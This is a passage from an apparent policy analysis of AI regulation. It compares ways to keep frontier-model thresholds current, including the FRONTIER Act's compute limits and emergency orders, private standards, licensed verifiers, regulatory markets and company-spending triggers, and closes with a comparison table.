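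The FRONTIER Act's orders would still not cover an efficient model trained from scratch with less than 10^26 FLOP, however dangerous it was. Drug scheduling has no comparable gap, because the DEA can issue a temporary order for a drug that no existing rule covers, which gives it time to write a permanent rule. The FRONTIER Act's orders could give the Under Secretary time to tighten the requirements for safety frameworks, but not to bring smaller models under the law, because section 3(f) only allows the thresholds to rise.

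The bill might even remove faster alternatives. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The export control bureau, for example, might no longer be able to use its exemption from ordinary rulemaking to restrict a model for that reason. This would protect developers from improvised bans and make one cabinet member clearly accountable. But any mistake in section 8, such as the 10^26 limit, would affect the whole federal government.

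### Technical standards and the limits on private bodies

Agencies often save time by adopting private technical standards. A rule can require a building's wiring or a factory's pressure vessels to meet an engineering association's published standard without repeating its text. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. An AI rule might adopt a private standard for counting FLOP or testing a model's knowledge of biology.

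Incorporating a private standard by reference does little to shorten the delay in federal regulation, because an agency can normally incorporate only a specific edition. Later editions do not apply until the agency amends its rule. A standards association might update its test every three months while the law still required a version from two years earlier.

Congress could write a statute that automatically adopted each new edition of a private body's standard, but that would give the body power over other people. The Supreme Court has treated this more severely than delegation to agencies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a revised scheme in which the producers could propose minimum prices but a government commission made the decisions.

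A recent example is the private authority that Congress empowered in 2020 to write national doping and safety rules for racehorses. The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute. In November 2022 the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that this gave the authority too much power, because the FTC could not reject a rule it merely thought unwise. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules, and the court later accepted that this had solved the problem with rulemaking. The court still objected to the authority's enforcement powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court told it to reconsider that decision.

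The horse racing law also lets an agency keep control without taking years. The FTC publishes each proposed rule for comment and must approve or reject it within 60 days. A private AI standards body could propose a new compute threshold each year, with a similar deadline for the government's review. The threshold would become outdated by a factor of about 1.2 during that review, and the private body's own discussions would add to the delay.

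State law may be more restrictive. Courts in several states have refused to let legislatures automatically adopt future editions of private standards, and the only American laws on frontier models so far are state laws.

Industry influence is probably a bigger problem than the constitutional limits. Developers employ many of the people who know enough to write an AI testing standard. Those experts could choose a benchmark that their employers' models pass easily, or a way of counting compute that keeps those models below the threshold. An agency with few experts would have trouble noticing either choice.

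### Verifiers with a licence to lose

The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the technical judgment to independent verification organizations. A company seeking a licence to act as a verifier would give the Under Secretary a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and how it would update them as models changed. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that technological advances had made the verifier's methods obsolete.

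A verifier could improve its tests without waiting for the government to amend a regulation. Its reporting deadlines would also be far shorter than any rulemaking could achieve. It would report on each developer at least every six months. If it discovered that a model had become more dangerous and an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to send a new report within seven days. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

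The verifiers could not change the compute threshold, so this speed would apply only to how the government checks developers the law already covers. A very large company that had never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would not need a verifier.

The constitutional risk seems moderate. Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is a question of values as much as engineering, but they would mostly report and recommend. The bill itself does not require developers to follow every recommendation, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some cases.

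The arrangement would be easier to game than to challenge in court. Each developer would choose its own verifier and, presumably, pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had a similar relationship with the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and many of those ratings proved far too high. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, a requirement that verifiers be independent of the AI industry, and a yearly GAO report on the market.

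The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a strong incentive to be careful, but the bill weakens another by protecting them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where deliberate misconduct causes death or serious injury.

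A threat to revoke licences also works only if the government can carry it out. If just two verifiers had licences, revoking one for outdated methods could leave several developers waiting for the other. The Under Secretary would need enough experts to recognise an outdated test, and that expertise is much of what the arrangement is supposed to supply.

### Regulatory markets

The idea of using competing verifiers owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments should set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and more effective methods, while the government would check results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

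Government rules would go out of date more slowly if they set outcomes and left the methods to private regulators. A maximum accident rate for self-driving cars remains meaningful however the cars work, whereas a rule about their sensors might soon be useless. In principle, a government could tell private regulators to keep the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack below a certain level and let them decide which models to examine, in which case the law might not need a compute threshold.

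However, nobody can measure that outcome directly. If private regulators oversaw car safety, a government could soon tell which ones were doing a poor job, because thousands of accidents happen every week. AI catastrophes are still hypothetical, so a lax regulator could have a perfect record for years, attract developers by charging less and asking fewer questions, and lose its licence only after a disaster. The government would have to judge private regulators by their methods instead of their results, and those methods can become outdated.

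The FRONTIER Act would give officials more control than Hadfield and Clark's proposal, but also more to keep up to date. The Under Secretary would approve each verifier's methods in advance, and the government would keep its own rules and emergency powers.

### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of the updating problem by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

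Supporters of regulating frontier AI companies rather than individual models argue that the companies change much less quickly than their models do, and that legislators can more easily follow changes in the companies. Banks and insurers face similar company-level rules because their products change quickly and vary widely. Drug regulation instead focuses on individual products, which take years to develop and then stay the same.

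The paper also gives several reasons to distrust model-based thresholds. Shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Counting compute is also becoming harder. A regulator might have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release. If a covered model invents a more efficient design, the law would need to specify whether it also covers a smaller model that uses that design.

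Duties that apply to a whole company can deal with risks that do not depend on any one model. For example, a foreign government might steal the company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together could also be more dangerous than one large model.

Sam McCandlish's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models strengthens the case for a spending threshold. A $1 billion threshold would cover Anthropic however little compute its models took to train, and the duties it triggers could extend to all of those models.

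Company thresholds are easy to defend in court and fairly easy to check, because companies already keep accounts. A developer might try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic in banking and labour law, and that there are so few frontier developers that any attempt would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act would count affiliates together over three years, which would make the tactic even harder to use.

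The more serious weakness is underinclusion. If training efficiency improves 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.5×, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.1 million in three years, and a company far below the $1 billion threshold could build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer, although they think the largest developers would still need special rules.

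Whether a company test helps or hurts also depends on how a law combines it with a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act's financial tests apply only to developers above 10^26 FLOP, so they can only narrow the group of covered developers. A law that covered companies meeting either test would include both a rich developer of efficient models and a smaller company with one enormous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both combinations without choosing between them.

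### Bounded updates and predictability for firms

Frequent threshold changes can be costly for developers. A company might plan a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold is 10^26, raise money and rent chips on that basis, and then find halfway through that the threshold has fallen to 3.3 × 10^25. It would then need a safety framework, incident reporting and perhaps an auditor. This would be harder for a startup to manage than for a large laboratory.

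Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI take this objection seriously but still consider updating perhaps the most important part of an AI policy. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), they identify three obstacles: unpredictable changes, agencies that overextend their powers, and agencies that lack the knowledge to choose a good number.

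They propose giving a named body the power to update the definition but limiting how it can use that power. The statute would include a purpose clause, for example one that allowed updates to cover only the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a particular risk. It would also specify what evidence the body must consider, when it must conduct reviews, and how much notice it must give. The body would need enough staff, data and outside experts, and the ability to act between reviews when necessary.

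Arnold and Bernardo also suggest adjusting the duties instead of the threshold. A law could exempt small companies, give them lighter duties, or lift the duties on a model that had been in use for months without adding to a particular risk. Mistakes in the threshold would then do less harm, so the agency would not have to revise it as often.

Purpose clauses should help in court because they provide the clear authority and guiding principle that judges look for. They work less well if they combine conflicting aims, such as covering only the most advanced models and covering every dangerous one.

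The FRONTIER Act follows only part of this advice. It names an official, states a purpose and requires regular reviews, but it creates the office in its list of definitions and authorises no money for it. The fees it allows would cover only the cost of registering large developers. Its sponsors could fix this if they reintroduce the bill in the next Congress. Democrats will hold majorities in both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

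Developers can plan around a threshold that falls by a known amount each January, perhaps more easily than around a fixed one that Congress might replace at any time. A law could also exempt training runs already under way. Advance notice, however, would leave each number out of date when it took effect. Assuming a change of 3× a year, a number announced six months early would be off by a factor of 1.7, and one announced a year early would be off by a factor of three. The agency could correct for this by forecasting the change, but its forecast might be wrong.

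A reasonable compromise would use a cautious index as the default and let a well-funded agency replace it once a year, within limits set by the legislature. Temporary orders could cover dangerous models that the threshold did not. Developers would know the likely threshold several years ahead, and it would keep adjusting even if the agency did nothing. The agency would still need reliable figures for training compute and capabilities, and the law would have to require developers to provide them.

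The table compares the designs separately. The lags assume that everyone meets their deadlines.

| Design | Revision lag | Can it move both ways? | Prospects in court | Who is accountable? | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index in a statute | About a month | Yes, if the formula allows | Very good | Legislators who chose the formula | Withholding data, if the agency measures the rate |
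| Definition relative to the best models | None, or the time needed to collect data | Yes | Good | Legislators, and whoever measures the best models | Hiding large training runs |
| Deadline with a default | Up to a year | Yes | Good | The agency | Delay by people who prefer the default |
| Yearly rulemaking calendar | About six months | Yes | Fairly good | The agency | Overwhelming the agency with objections |
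| Expiry date | The length of the term | Yes | Very good | Legislators | Blocking renewal |
| Temporary order, as in drug law | 30 days | Yes, for one model at a time | Good, after *Touby* | A named official | Releasing a modified model |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | None | Yes, for one model at a time | Untested | Secretary of Commerce | Staying below 10^26 FLOP |
| Private standard with agency approval | Two months, plus drafting | Yes | Good if the agency can change it | The agency | Industry control of the drafting |
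| Licensed verifiers or regulatory markets | Days to six months, for tests only | Does not change the threshold | Fairly good | Divided between verifiers and government | Choosing a lenient verifier |
| Company spending threshold | A new statute, but less often | Yes | Very good | Legislators | Splitting spending among subsidiaries |
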